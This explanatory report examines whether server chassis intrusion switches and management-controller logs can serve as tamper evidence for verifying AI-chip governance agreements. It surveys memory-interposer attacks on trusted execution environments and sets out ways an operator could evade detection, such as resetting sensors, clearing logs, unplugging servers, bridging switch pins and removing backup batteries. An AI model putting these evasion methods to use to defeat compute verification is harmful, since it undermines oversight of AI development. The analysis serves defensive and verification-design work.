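# Chassis intrusion sensors and management controller logs as tamper evidence for AI servers

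## What are intrusion switches, management controllers and tamper evidence?

A chassis intrusion switch is a small switch inside a computer's case that opens or closes a circuit when someone takes the cover off. Many rack servers, the flat machines that fill data center cabinets, have one. The server's main board also holds a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that monitors and controls the machine and runs separately from the main processors. When the switch changes state, the BMC records the change in a log and, if an administrator has configured it to, sends an alert to a screen elsewhere.

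Server makers sell these parts as ordinary maintenance and security features, but they could also help an outside party check a rule or agreement about AI chips. Companies train and run large AI models on servers that contain many of these specialized chips, and the outside party might want evidence that nobody had opened the servers and changed what was inside. Seals, an older way of getting such evidence, are labels, wires or bolts that nobody should be able to remove and put back without visible damage.

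### The management controller

A server of this kind has two computers in one case. The larger is the host, whose main processors and operating system run the customer's work. The smaller is the baseboard management controller (BMC). Lambert (2016) describes a typical BMC as a specialized system-on-a-chip (a processor and its supporting circuits on a single piece of silicon) with its own memory, permanent storage, sensors and embedded version of Linux. The BMC also has its own network software, and the server maker Supermicro acknowledges in its *BMC Server Management Feature Guide* (2022) that attackers can target this software like any other.

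A server's BMC keeps running after the host shuts down because the server still receives power. Oracle explains in its manual for the Sun Server X2-4 that only unplugging the power cords removes power completely. Engineers designed BMCs this way because administrators need them most when the host is not working, for example to restart a server from another city or find out why it failed. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes BMCs as trusted components that allow remote management "even when the system is shut down".

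SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers* lists temperature, voltage, humidity and fan speeds as things a BMC monitors. The intrusion switch is another routine input of this kind. An administrator can also use the BMC to control the host, including turning it on and off, choosing what it boots from, replacing the firmware that boots it, and working at a remote console as if using the machine's own keyboard and screen.

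All this makes the controller an attractive target. The NSA (2023), the US signals intelligence agency, calls BMC firmware "highly privileged" and warns that an attacker who controls it could disable security features that protect the host's start-up, or alter data on the attached drives. This matters for tamper evidence because the component that reports whether the lid has been opened can also change much of what is inside the server.

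Administrators reach the BMC mainly through the host or over the network. On the host, management software running under the operating system passes commands to the controller over a connection inside the machine. On the network, the BMC has its own address and responds whether or not the host is running. Some controllers have their own network socket and some share the host's. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page for its iDRAC9 controller lists both arrangements, along with a USB port for a technician at the rack. The NSA and CISA advise keeping BMC traffic on a separate virtual network, so that someone who gets into the office or customer network does not find the controllers there too. Large data centers normally use the network route because checking thousands of machines in person is impractical.

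### IPMI and Redfish

Two standards are meant to let an administrator use the same commands on BMCs in servers from different makers. The older is IPMI, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface, which Intel, Hewlett-Packard, NEC and Dell wrote and first released in 1998. When the four companies announced version 2.0 in February 2004, Intel (2004) expected more than 160 companies to support it. The newer standard is Redfish, which the industry body DMTF released in August 2015 and still maintains. With Redfish, a program sends the BMC a web request and gets back structured text with named fields, whereas IPMI uses compact messages full of numeric codes. Dell, HP and Intel had helped write IPMI, and according to DMTF (2015) they were also among the companies leading the group that developed Redfish.

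Redfish is slowly displacing IPMI. In June 2020, IPMI's sponsors announced in Intel's *Joint Message from the IPMI Promoters* (2020) that they planned no further updates, and they named Redfish as an example of a more modern interface. Oracle (2020) gave notice that a future firmware release for its controllers would disable IPMI 2.0 sessions by default. DMTF is still extending Redfish, most recently in its *Redfish Schema Bundle Readme* (2026), dated April, and counts graphics processors and AI data centers among the equipment that Redfish now covers.

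IPMI is still in use, though. Dell offers both IPMI and Redfish on the same controller, and old machines can even become more dependent on IPMI. Tantsur (2025), in *Notice of removal*, told users of Metal3, an open-source server-management project, that it was dropping its dedicated drivers for iLO 4, an older Hewlett Packard Enterprise controller, because the vendor now concentrates on Redfish. Owners of those controllers will have only the IPMI driver left.

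The system event log (SEL) is the list of hardware events that the BMC keeps in its own storage, in a format that IPMI sets. The IPMI specification gives the reason for keeping the log there and not on the host: if a fault disables the main processors, an engineer can still read what happened just before. The specification was written with breakdowns in mind. It includes "system physical security" among the things a controller may monitor, but in a list that begins with temperatures, voltages and fans, and the BMC records an opened lid in the SEL the same way it records a failed fan.

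### Tamper-evident, tamper-resistant, tamper-responding

Engineers who protect equipment against interference use several terms that sound alike.

A tamper-resistant device is hard to get into. An everyday example is a screw with an odd-shaped head that an ordinary screwdriver can't turn. A tamper-evident device may be easy to get into, but tampering leaves a sign that a later inspection can find, like the plastic ring that snaps when someone first opens a water bottle. A tamper-responding device acts when it detects an attack. For example, if someone forces open a card payment terminal in a shop, the terminal erases the secret keys that protect card data. The idea is older than electronics, and some mechanical cipher machines lost their key settings when anyone opened the case.

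*Physical Security Attacks & Defenses* (Weingart, 1999), a set of slides from IBM's research center, sorts defenses into tamper resistance, evidence, detection and response. Resistance includes guards, sheer weight and coatings on chips. Evidence includes holographic seals, paint that "bleeds" when someone disturbs it, and materials that show fine cracks. Detection covers membranes and sensors that register an attack as it happens, and response includes erasing secrets.

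An intrusion switch fits most naturally under detection. It doesn't keep the lid on or mark the case, so a person who looks at the closed server afterwards sees nothing unusual. Some machines also respond to being opened. On Oracle's X2-4, removing the cover while the host is running immediately cuts the host's power, without an orderly shutdown, and the host will not start again until the cover is back on. Any evidence from the switch is in the sensor state and the log. Anyone can see the broken ring on a bottle cap, but an inspector checking a switch has to rely on a record, and therefore on the controller that wrote it and on anyone who has been able to change it since.

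### One opening, from lid to reset

Suppose a memory module fails in one of several hundred servers in a room. An administrator books a repair, shuts down the host remotely, and sends a technician. The technician slides the server forward on its rails, leaves the power cords plugged in, and lifts the lid.

The closed lid no longer holds the intrusion switch in place, so the switch changes position. The BMC, still running on the remaining power, detects the change and adds an entry to the SEL with the sensor type and the event. On some models, the switch's circuit also includes a latch, which stays set after the switch moves until something resets it.

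The next step depends on how the administrator has configured the system. Under IPMI, the BMC can compare each event with a table of filters and, if one matches, send an alert over the network without help from software on the host. If the administrator has listed more than one destination, it can try a second after the first. Alternatively, a monitoring system can ask the BMC for its state at intervals. Redfish includes an intrusion sensor entry in its description of a chassis, and DMTF allows the server maker to combine several physical sensors into that one reported state. Either way, the monitoring system shows a warning that a particular server's cover is open. The person on duty checks the list of booked repairs, finds the one for the memory module, and takes no further action. That check is the only step at which anyone judges whether the opening was legitimate, because the switch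 would respond in the same way if a thief opened the lid.

The technician swaps the module and closes the case. On some servers, such as Oracle's, the sensor returns to normal by itself once the cover is properly back in place. On others, the warning stays until somebody re-arms the sensor, which means resetting it to normal so that it can report a new opening. Nutanix's *Chassis Intrusion Feature* (2021), a support note from a maker of data-center systems, describes this second design with the same example, a top cover removed to replace a part. The machine has no physical reset button, so an administrator has to log in to the BMC's web page and reset the sensor there. Redfish supports both designs with a setting for how the sensor re-arms. If the setting is manual, an administrator's software can write the state back to "Normal".

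IPMI has separate commands for resetting the sensor and clearing the log. After the reset in this example, the sensor's current state looks the same as it did before the repair, but the SEL entry remains until someone clears the log or a newer record overwrites it. An inspector who checked only the sensor state could not learn what happened last month.

### Three possible adversaries

Whether such a record is good evidence depends on whom it is meant to detect. Three parties could have opened the server, and they differ mainly in what else they control.

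One is an outsider: a thief after the chips or drives, or a spy who wants to add something to the machine. This person may reach the server but normally has no login to its BMC. Oracle clearly has this case in mind when it recommends the sensor for servers in "a remote or uncontrolled location", so that administrators can be confident nobody has physically tampered with the machine.

Another possible intruder is a dishonest employee or contractor, who has a badge and a plausible reason to open a server. Nutanix's design makes sense against this person as well as against a burglar. The company says that leaving out a reset button makes it hard for a potential intruder to reset the sensor without authorization, and that includes a technician with no administrator password. How much this protects the owner depends on who holds the BMC passwords. If the technicians have them, a dishonest one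 can open the case, close it and reset the sensor alone, and the owner has to rely on an alert having gone out first.

The remaining party is the operator, the company or agency that owns or runs the servers and holds their administrator credentials. The operator counts as an adversary when an outside party, the verifier, wants evidence that the operator has not opened or altered its own AI servers. It would not normally be listed as one in a commercial setting, because it bought the sensor and receives its alerts. Under verification, however, the technician and the administrator who re-arms the sensor both work for the party under suspicion, which also owns the monitoring system that receives the alerts. After a forbidden modification, the administrator can reset the sensor by sending the BMC the same request, with the same valid password, as after an honest repair.

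The intrusion sensor was a tool for owners to use against thieves and dishonest staff. Oracle writes of "unauthorized and inadvertent removal" of the cover, and it is the owner who authorizes removal. Nutanix describes the administrator's login as the safeguard. Neither company treats the administrator as a threat, which is reasonable for a product whose buyer employs the administrator.

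## Why does it matter whether an AI server has been opened?

Rules about AI chips usually concern things like how much computing went into training a model or how many chips worked on it together. A lid switch can't measure these, so a verifier would need other evidence. Much of that evidence would come from hardware inside the server, which someone who opens the case can change.

### What someone can do with the lid off

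The simplest thing an operator can do with an opened server is remove its accelerators, the specialized chips that do the AI work. The operator can then install them in a machine the verifier doesn't know about and leave the old server in its rack. Each compute tray of NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack system with 72 accelerators, holds four of them, so an operator could remove several by opening one tray. An operator could also replace a working accelerator with a dead one and report a breakdown. In *Part II*, a report on hardware that would let AI developers prove how they use their chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider how a company might cheat on a domestic rule. They expect a company facing random inspections to hide its tampering well or to tamper with only a few devices, which it could then report as "lost".

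An open case also gives access to the wiring. Data travels between the processor and its memory over wires called the memory bus, and between accelerators over faster links called the interconnect. Someone who adds a small device to either can copy or alter the data in transit. If a rule limits how many accelerators may work together, an operator could use bridge devices, which Petrie and Aarne mention, to join clusters that are supposed to be separate.

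An attacker who opens the server can write directly to the memory chips on the main board that hold its startup firmware, bypassing the usual update procedure. Many devices run only firmware digitally signed by the manufacturer, but Petrie and Aarne point out that on chips without the right protection, a person with physical access can disturb the signature check so that it passes when it shouldn't.

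Some proposals would also put the verifier's own monitoring device inside the server, for example in a spare expansion slot, to read the accelerator's memory. Petrie and Aarne think an attacker could separate such an add-on from the accelerator more easily than a monitor built into the chip. A sophisticated operator might also feed the add-on false readings, because the data passes through several other components first.

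The number of servers the operator has to open depends on the aim. Petrie and Aarne estimate that stealing sensitive data might require modifying a single device, while escaping a licensing restriction might require modifying thousands or millions.

### The memory attacks of 2025

A verifier could try to use a trusted execution environment (TEE) to learn what a server computes. A TEE is a protected mode in which the processor encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. The processor can also sign an attestation, a statement of what software is running there. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data.

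The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on ways to record how a developer trained a model, using trusted execution environments (TEEs). In EQTY Lab's design, keys in the processor and the accelerator sign a record of the software and data so that an auditor can check it later. Petrie and Aarne expected such systems to be fairly quick to deploy but probably not secure against a sophisticated operator with unrestricted physical access.

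Later that year, university researchers published three attacks that supported this doubt. All three used an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard, so someone had to open the server to install it.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built one of them, WireTap, from secondhand electronics for less than $1,000. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they extracted the attestation key for SGX, one of Intel's two TEE technologies. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built another, Battering RAM, with hardware that KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. It gave them arbitrary read and write access to memory that SGX should protect, as Intel acknowledges, and SecurityWeek reports that it also breaks SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent. Both attacks targeted servers with DDR4, an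 older type of memory.

The third attack, TEE.fail, extended this to DDR5, the newer type. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that their setup cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from an Intel server with fifth-generation Xeon processors and a fully up-to-date security status, so installing Intel's patches would not have prevented the attack. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they took signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine. Intel (2025) says its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors are also affected.

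TEE.fail requires physical access and control of the operating system, and neither requirement would stop the server's own operator. Schneier's account gives the attack time as three minutes, while a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, gives 15.

For AI servers, the most important result concerns NVIDIA's confidential computing, which extends this kind of protection to accelerators. With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false attestations on any processor. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran accelerator workloads without TEE protection while still passing the check. A press report, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, links this result to NVIDIA's H100, H200, B100 and B200 data-center chips. A verifier would receive a false statement with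 a valid signature, and it could even come from a server that nobody had opened, as long as the verifier still accepted the stolen key.

AMD and Intel do not treat these attacks as defects they must fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plan for mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel kept its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope.

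A repair would be difficult anyway. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled text, and an observer can learn to recognize it. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change this on current processors with an update. SGX on consumer processors resisted these attacks because its encryption varied with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which recounts this history, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not currently realistic.

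The remaining protection is the physical security of the data center. Chuang and colleagues advise users of TEEs to make sure they trust their cloud provider, and some services have started checking that a processor is physically in a secure cloud facility. This helps against outsiders, who can't walk into one of Google's data centers and install interposers, but it helps much less when the suspected party runs the data center. Chuang and colleagues found the same problem at BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system that relies on Intel's TEEs to prevent its operators from cheating. They showed that a malicious operator could extract secrets and profit from other people's transactions without detection. A verifier of AI servers who wants to rely on attestation would therefore need separate evidence that the operator had not opened the case.

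### What governance proposals ask of the case

Petrie and Aarne's report describes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). A flexHEG system consists mainly of a guarantee processor, which checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the hardware from physical tampering.

Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. They have in mind an operator who wants to cheat in secret and would be deterred by the risk of discovery. A promise about future use needs stronger protection, because detection won't deter a government that has decided to break a treaty openly. For such promises, they want the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently before an attacker can get around the rules. One option they discuss is reactive material on the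 chip that would burn out critical parts. Cutting the host's power, as Oracle's X2-4 does, is a much milder response.

An enclosure could surround a single chip, a circuit board, several accelerators in a tray, a rack, or even an entire data center. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to design and deploy because they don't have to fit around a particular chip. But they also give an attacker more surface to work on, and each successful break-in exposes more accelerators.

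The more hardware an enclosure holds, the more likely it is that something inside will need repair. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators, which suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, more than eight a day. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. Not every interruption requires someone to open a server, but a verifier at a site of that size should expect many innocent openings. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody reopen an enclosure, and they suggest building in spare accelerators so that it can stay shut after a few failures.

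Their survey of enclosure options does not include the ordinary chassis intrusion switch. For active sensing, they discuss conductive mesh in the enclosure walls and radio measurements of the enclosure's interior, with a battery to keep the sensors running if someone disconnects the power. For quicker deployment, they suggest seals, locks and cameras. They discuss the BMC for a different purpose, suggesting that a trustworthy replacement for it could serve as the guarantee processor. This replacement would be relatively easy to swap in, but because it sits away from the main data path, an attacker might more easily give it false readings.

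In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues treat enclosures as a separate component of verification and compare enclosures of different sizes. The report's contents list has no heading for intrusion sensors. They assume, pessimistically, that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, so checks must reach small sites as well as large ones. Guards and frequent inspections become expensive under that assumption, which is a reason to consider sensors that server makers already install.

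*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) working paper by Cankaya, places the strictest demands on the building. Its system is designed for an agreement between rival states, and physical security is a prerequisite. Guards, access controls and inspections must ensure that the monitoring devices are in place and correctly wired, and tamper-evident seals are never the only layer of defense. The verifier would continuously monitor the perimeter, who enters the data center and which devices they touch. Random inspections would cover critical components and any seals.

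Cankaya's lists of what to monitor and inspect don't include a lid switch. They do include a rule that each side of an agreement would distrust any information-processing chip it had not made and assembled domestically, even after inspection. In most such agreements, this would rule out the BMC and therefore its log of openings. The switch does better on practical grounds, because many servers leave the factory with one already fitted, and Cankaya wants monitoring equipment to be ready within weeks or months and to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

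In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) surveys 20 hardware mechanisms and argues against requiring any of them to be absolutely tamper-proof. Ansari considers the appropriate standard to be tamper-evident assurance like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The abstract and introduction, where Ansari sets this standard, do not mention intrusion sensors.

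However, Ansari's assessment of another existing component may also apply to the intrusion switch. Accelerators already contain counters that record how many calculations they perform. Adapting these counters would be the cheapest way to meter AI computing, but Ansari considers it the weakest against an adversary, because firmware can access the counters and engineers designed them for debugging. Ansari would use them in the near term for domestic regulation, where the companies cooperate. Engineers also designed the intrusion switch for a different purpose, and it would probably be most useful in similarly cooperative settings.

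### How good the evidence has to be

Tamper evidence can deter cheating even if it is imperfect. Cankaya borrows a condition from cryptography, under which an operator who wants to stay undetected has no reason to cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Suppose a sensor catches only one opening in ten, and the operator needs to open 50 servers. If the chance of detection is independent for each opening, the chance that all 50 go unnoticed is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This is roughly why Petrie and Aarne can accept seals that experts have reportedly defeated. They think an attacker would struggle to defeat the seals unnoticed on a large fraction of a data center's accelerators.

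The calculation fails if the risks are not independent. An administrator who can erase the record of an opening on one server can probably do so on all 50, so the chance of detection hardly grows with the number of servers. A sensor that misses some openings but whose record the operator cannot alter or erase may therefore be more useful to a verifier than a very sensitive one whose log the operator can edit.

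The verifier also can't count on a cheater having to open many servers, because opening one can be enough. TEE.fail takes minutes and extracts a key that the operator can use elsewhere. To detect this attack, the sensor would have to register one brief opening of one machine, and the verifier would have to distinguish it from a repair or a fault. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheater can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction, but also that an agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as a violation.

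### Tampering with the lid on

Even a perfect record of openings would miss attacks that don't require opening the server. BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the team behind Battering RAM, caused memory modules to misreport their size at start-up, and AMD's protection then failed to reveal that someone had compromised a virtual machine. According to *AMD's trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack*, this took about $10 of hardware or, in some cases, only software. In the software-only cases, an operator could carry out the attack without opening the server. Intel and AMD have since fixed the vulnerability.

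An administrator can also replace the host's start-up firmware remotely through the BMC, without moving the lid switch. Some of that firmware has considerable influence over the processor. *Fabricked* (2026) describes how AMD lets the motherboard vendor's firmware set up parts of the processor's internal interconnect almost freely, even though AMD does not treat that firmware as trusted. A separate secure processor checks the initial settings.

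Other changes happen before the server arrives. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM interposer could be installed in the supply chain. If it were, a record that begins at delivery would show that the lid had stayed closed since then. Petrie and Aarne also worry that a state might introduce backdoors during design or manufacturing.

Some tampering takes place outside the case. An operator could change the cabling between servers to combine clusters that should be separate, or move an unopened server to another site. Petrie and Aarne also mention attacks that exploit flaws in the monitoring firmware or loopholes in the rules it applies, and the theft of keys that authorize devices.

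An operator can violate the agreement without any tampering, by running a permitted AI model on unaltered hardware for a forbidden purpose. Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to defend against.

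## How does an intrusion switch detect an open lid, and what does it miss?

A verifier has a chance to notice attacks that require opening the case. On an ordinary server, detection starts with the voltage on a single wire. If the wiring is faulty or the power cord is unplugged, the server may fail to log the opening, even if nobody tampers with the log.

### The circuit

*Intrusion Detection Guide*, a tutorial updated in April 2026, describes the circuit for engineers who build servers with OpenBMC, open-source firmware for BMCs. The tutorial is not affiliated with the OpenBMC project.

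One contact of the switch connects to ground (0 volts) and the other to an input pin on the BMC's chip. Inside the chip, a pull-up resistor of about 40,000 ohms connects that pin to a 3.3-volt supply, which stays on as long as the server has mains power.

With the lid on, the two contacts touch and connect the pin directly to ground. The resistor lets through less than a tenth of a milliamp, which is too little to raise the voltage, so the pin stays near 0 volts. When the lid comes off, the contacts separate and break the path to ground. The resistor then pulls the pin up to 3.3 volts, which the software treats as an open lid. Engineers call this switch "normally closed" because its contacts touch in the normal state, with the lid on.

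The advantage of this wiring is that a broken circuit triggers the same alert as an open lid. If a wire snaps, a connector corrodes or a solder joint fails, the path to ground is lost and the BMC reports an opening that didn't happen, so someone inspects the server.

With the opposite wiring, the contacts touch only when the lid is off, and a resistor holds the pin at the closed-lid voltage until they touch. If a wire breaks, the voltage can't change, so the server looks closed even when the lid is off. The tutorial warns against this arrangement, but some machines use this kind of switch. Northern Micro's *Chassis Intrusion*, a support page for a desktop computer, describes a switch that closes when the cover comes off.

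A short circuit can defeat normally closed wiring. If the two wires touch anywhere between the switch and the board, the pin has a path to ground whether the lid is open or closed. Asus uses this effect deliberately on its RS520-E8-RS12-E server board, which comes with a small removable cap that joins the two intrusion pins to disable the function. A server with the cap on would presumably give the same reading as one whose lid had stayed closed. The wiring therefore protects well against accidents and cut wires, but poorly against anyone who can reach the two pins.

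Designers also have to decide how long a signal must last before it counts, because contacts can bounce and electrical noise can look like a brief opening. Intel's 700-series desktop chipsets wait for two ticks of the real-time clock, about 60 microseconds at the usual clock speed. The example settings in *Intrusion Detection Guide* wait five seconds. A server with those settings would miss a lid opening shorter than that, although five seconds is hardly long enough to replace a memory module.

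### Live sensing and latched sensing

In the circuit described so far, the voltage shows only whether the lid is off now. To record an earlier opening, the server needs either software that was running at the time or a latch.

Intel's chipsets have a latch that sets a single bit to 1 when the lid is opened and keeps it at 1 after the lid goes back on. Software clears the bit by writing to it, but the bit remains at 1 if the lid is still off (Intel, 2025). Software can therefore check whether the lid is off now by clearing the bit and reading it again. Clearing the bit also erases the chip's only record of an earlier opening, so software has to save that record elsewhere first.

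Delvare, in *hwmon*, defined a standard Linux intrusion alarm for such latches. It stays on until a user clears it, whereas Linux's ordinary hardware alarms clear when software reads them. Not every monitoring chip contains the latch. The ADM9240, according to notes Delvare updated, can send a 20-millisecond pulse to reset a latch elsewhere on the board.

When someone unplugs the server, however, the BMC stops and an ordinary latch loses its state. Only a circuit with its own battery can register an opening during that time. Intel keeps its intrusion bit in the part of the chip powered by the small battery that keeps the clock running. According to *Chassis Intrusion Input*, an extract from the datasheet for the ADM1026, another monitoring chip, the ADM1026 also detects an opening while the computer is off, provided the battery is connected, and raises the alert when power returns.

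Many vendors claim less than this for their sensors. Northern Micro describes an alert for a cover removed while the computer is on. Oracle says the X2-4's sensor responds when someone removes the cover while the power cords are connected, which it calls an "improper service action". A technician who follows the proper procedure unplugs the server first, so a sensor that needs power to detect the opening will miss it if the cover is back on before the power returns.

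An operator can avoid an intrusion event just by servicing the machine correctly, with the power cords unplugged, which is awkward for a verifier. The monitoring system would lose contact with the BMC while the cords were out, but an outage can have many causes.

### How long the battery lasts

To cover openings without power, *Intrusion Detection Guide* proposes a separate latch made from two logic gates and a CR2032 coin cell, the flat 3-volt battery that also keeps the clock running in many computers. Its designers want the latch to draw less than 5 microamps from the cell, which has a nominal capacity of 220 milliamp-hours. At the full 5 microamps, the life of the cell is

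220 mAh ÷ 5 µA = 220,000 µAh ÷ 5 µA = 44,000 hours, or about five years.

The five-year figure applies to a server that stays unplugged the whole time, for example in a warehouse. The cell should last longer in a working server, because two diodes let the latch draw on whichever supply has the higher voltage. The server's standby supply provides 3.3 volts and the cell 3.0, so the latch takes almost nothing from the cell while the server is plugged in. If leakage from poor components or a dirty board raised the draw to 10 microamps, the cell would last only two and a half years in storage.

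A dead cell is easy to overlook because the latch fails only when the server has no mains power, which is when it needs the battery. A verifier who relies on such a latch would need to know the cell's age or voltage. The tutorial suggests that the BMC warn when the cell falls below 2.5 volts.

### What OpenBMC does with the signal

The program in OpenBMC's *ChassisIntrusionSensor.cpp* (2018) can monitor the switch through a bare input pin, an Intel chipset or one of Linux's hardware-monitoring drivers. How much it can detect about an opening afterwards depends on which of these the server uses.

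The driver method supports the AST2600, a BMC chip from ASPEED with its own intrusion status bit. Ly explains in *intrusionsensor*, the code change that added this method, that software must clear the bit at every reading to get the current state. OpenBMC therefore reads the bit once a second and immediately writes a zero to it.

If a technician lifts the lid and puts it back half a second later, the bit changes to 1 and is still 1 at the next reading, so OpenBMC registers the opening even though it began and ended between two readings. The program reports the intrusion and clears the bit. A second later, the program reads 0 and, if the administrator has chosen automatic re-arming, sets the state back to "Normal".

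The chip's latch therefore records an opening for only about a second, long enough for the software to detect it. After that, the only lasting record is in the log, which is kept by the same BMC that clears the latch. *Hardware Management (Monitoring and Reporting)* describes a similar arrangement to OpenBMC's on the HP x4000, where the management controller cleared the latch in the monitoring chip and wrote the event to the SEL.

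With manual re-arming, the warning stays on after the lid is closed, but the program stores it only in working memory and starts in the "Normal" state every time. In the current code, restarting the BMC with the lid closed would clear the warning and leave only the log entry as evidence of it.

If the lid is opened while the server has no power, detection depends on whether the AST2600's intrusion bit survives until the BMC restarts. If a battery preserves the bit, OpenBMC would read 1 at its first check after the restart and report the opening late. If not, the opening is lost. Neither Ly nor the OpenBMC code shows which happens. According to *Intrusion Detection Guide*, the AST2600 has about 32 bytes of battery-backed memory, but the intrusion bit may not share that supply. A verifier would need to check ASPEED's datasheet or test the actual server by unplugging it, opening and closing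 the lid, reconnecting the power and seeing whether a report appears.

The bare-pin method would record no event for an opening that began before the BMC started and ended afterwards. The program doesn't read the pin when it starts, but waits for the voltage to change. If the lid is already off when the BMC starts, the state shows "Normal". When someone later closes the lid, the voltage changes, but the new reading is also "Normal", so the program takes no action. This conclusion is based on the code's logic, not a test on a server, and a manufacturer may have changed the code in its own version.

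The Intel method may not work at all. Matyukhin (2022), in *Intrusion sensor problem on Lewisburg C621*, asked OpenBMC's mailing list how a BMC could reset the intrusion bit in Intel's C621 server chipset. The datasheet seemed to show that the BMC could read the bit over its connection to the chipset but could not clear it. Without a reset, the bit would stay at 1 after the first opening and could not record later ones. Jason Bills, an Intel engineer, replied that Intel apparently never got this sensor fully working and did not support it on any of its platforms. He asked whether OpenBMC should remove the code. The datasheet and the source code both described an intrusion sensor, so a verifier who had read only those could assume it worked.

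### Removing the battery

A battery-backed latch can't hold its state without power. Its coin cell is inside the case, so a person who has unplugged the server and opened it can take the cell out. After they put the cell back and reconnect the cords, the latch doesn't reliably show that the case was opened.

*Intrusion Detection Guide* describes two detectors meant to close this gap. One is a comparator, a circuit that compares a fraction of the cell's voltage with a fixed reference and signals the BMC at once if the cell is removed. The comparator runs on the server's standby power, so it stops when someone unplugs the power cords. The other detector uses a random number, called a token, to cover the time the server is unplugged.

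The token works as follows:

1. While it has power, the BMC writes 16 random bytes into a small memory on its chip, which the coin cell keeps alive when the server is unplugged.
2. The BMC computes a keyed checksum of those bytes, a short code that nobody can produce without a secret key. It saves the checksum in a file on its permanent storage.
3. If someone removes the cell from the unplugged server, the memory loses its contents. On ASPEED's chips it comes back as all zeros, and on some chips from another maker, Nuvoton, as all ones.
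4. At the next start, the BMC computes the checksum again from whatever is in the memory. If the result doesn't match the file, the BMC reports that someone removed the battery.

A fixed number instead of a random one would be enough to detect a dead cell, but a careful intruder could put the cell back and write the known number into the memory again. The BMC therefore replaces the token at every start, at every orderly shutdown and every 15 minutes in between, so a copy that an intruder made last week no longer matches the file.

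The tutorial describes two ways to defeat this mechanism. An intruder who can write to the BMC's storage can restore an old token together with its matching file, although this works only once. An intruder who can both read the battery-backed memory and compute the keyed checksum can defeat the mechanism completely, a case the tutorial treats as out of scope. The key is stored in a file on the BMC that the root account, which has full control of the system, can read, so an operator with root access to its own BMCs has everything it needs to forge the result. The mechanism could still help an owner find out whether anyone tampered with a server during shipping or storage.

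There is also little evidence that the design works on a real machine. The tutorial's checks run in QEMU, a program that imitates the hardware, with simulated input pins. The tester simulates removing a battery by overwriting the memory with zeros. The tutorial still has a placeholder where it should identify the version of OpenBMC used.

The comparator's values also need correction, because the circuit as drawn would report a healthy cell as missing. The comparator reports a missing cell when its input is below 1.0 volt. By the tutorial's calculation, a healthy 3.0-volt cell gives an input of exactly 1.00 volt, which leaves no margin. That calculation omits a resistor shown in the diagram, which lowers the input to about 0.94 volts.

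The token could also cause false reports. If the BMC can't save the new file to its storage, or the system ends the shutdown routine early, the token and the file may no longer match, and the BMC then reports a removed battery after an ordinary restart. The owner's monitoring system needs special handling even for correct reports, because neither Redfish nor IPMI has a standard entry for battery removal and the tutorial defines its own.

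### What vendors do when the lid opens

Finished servers respond to an open lid differently depending on the maker. Oracle's X2-4 goes furthest by cutting power immediately. If an operator opened an X2-4 during a training run, the run would lose that machine, and the interruption might appear in records unrelated to the BMC. But the operator can avoid this by shutting the host down first.

On some Lenovo models, the customer has to add the sensor. Lenovo's *Install the intrusion switch*, written for the ST50 V2, includes steps for a switch supplied as a separate option. The installer fixes it to the chassis, connects its cable to the system board and turns on intrusion detection in the host's start-up settings. Two ST50 V2 servers may therefore look the same from outside even though only one can detect an opening.

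Dell treats an open cover as a critical event. But *Intrusion Information*, the help text for Dell's server management software, says some systems send no alert when someone removes the cover or the bezel (front panel), so somebody has to check the status page. Two models, the MX740C and the MX840C, lack the feature altogether.

Dell's R740XD2 also monitors its drive bay. The software treats the bay as normal until it has been open for five minutes, then reports a critical event. The delay spares the owner an alert for every routine drive replacement, but a person who pulls out a drive and closes the bay within five minutes also causes no critical event.

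An administrator can turn off intrusion detection on some boards. ASRock Rack's *How to enable/disable the chassis intrusion function by IPMITool?* (2025) explains how to do this from the server's operating system or remotely with the BMC's address and password. With detection off, opening the lid produces no log entry. ASRock Rack also advises readers to check that the board has an intrusion sensor.

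An empty intrusion log can mean that nobody opened the server, or that the switch is missing, disconnected or disabled. An inspector can rule out most innocent reasons for a non-working switch by having someone lift the lid once at the start of the monitoring period and checking that the log records an event.

### Getting past a working switch

Even a sensor that passes this check detects only whether its own contacts are touching. Someone can make an open server look closed by holding the contacts together or joining the two pins on the board. The BMC can't detect this because its input has only two values, and a bypassed switch produces the same value as a closed lid.

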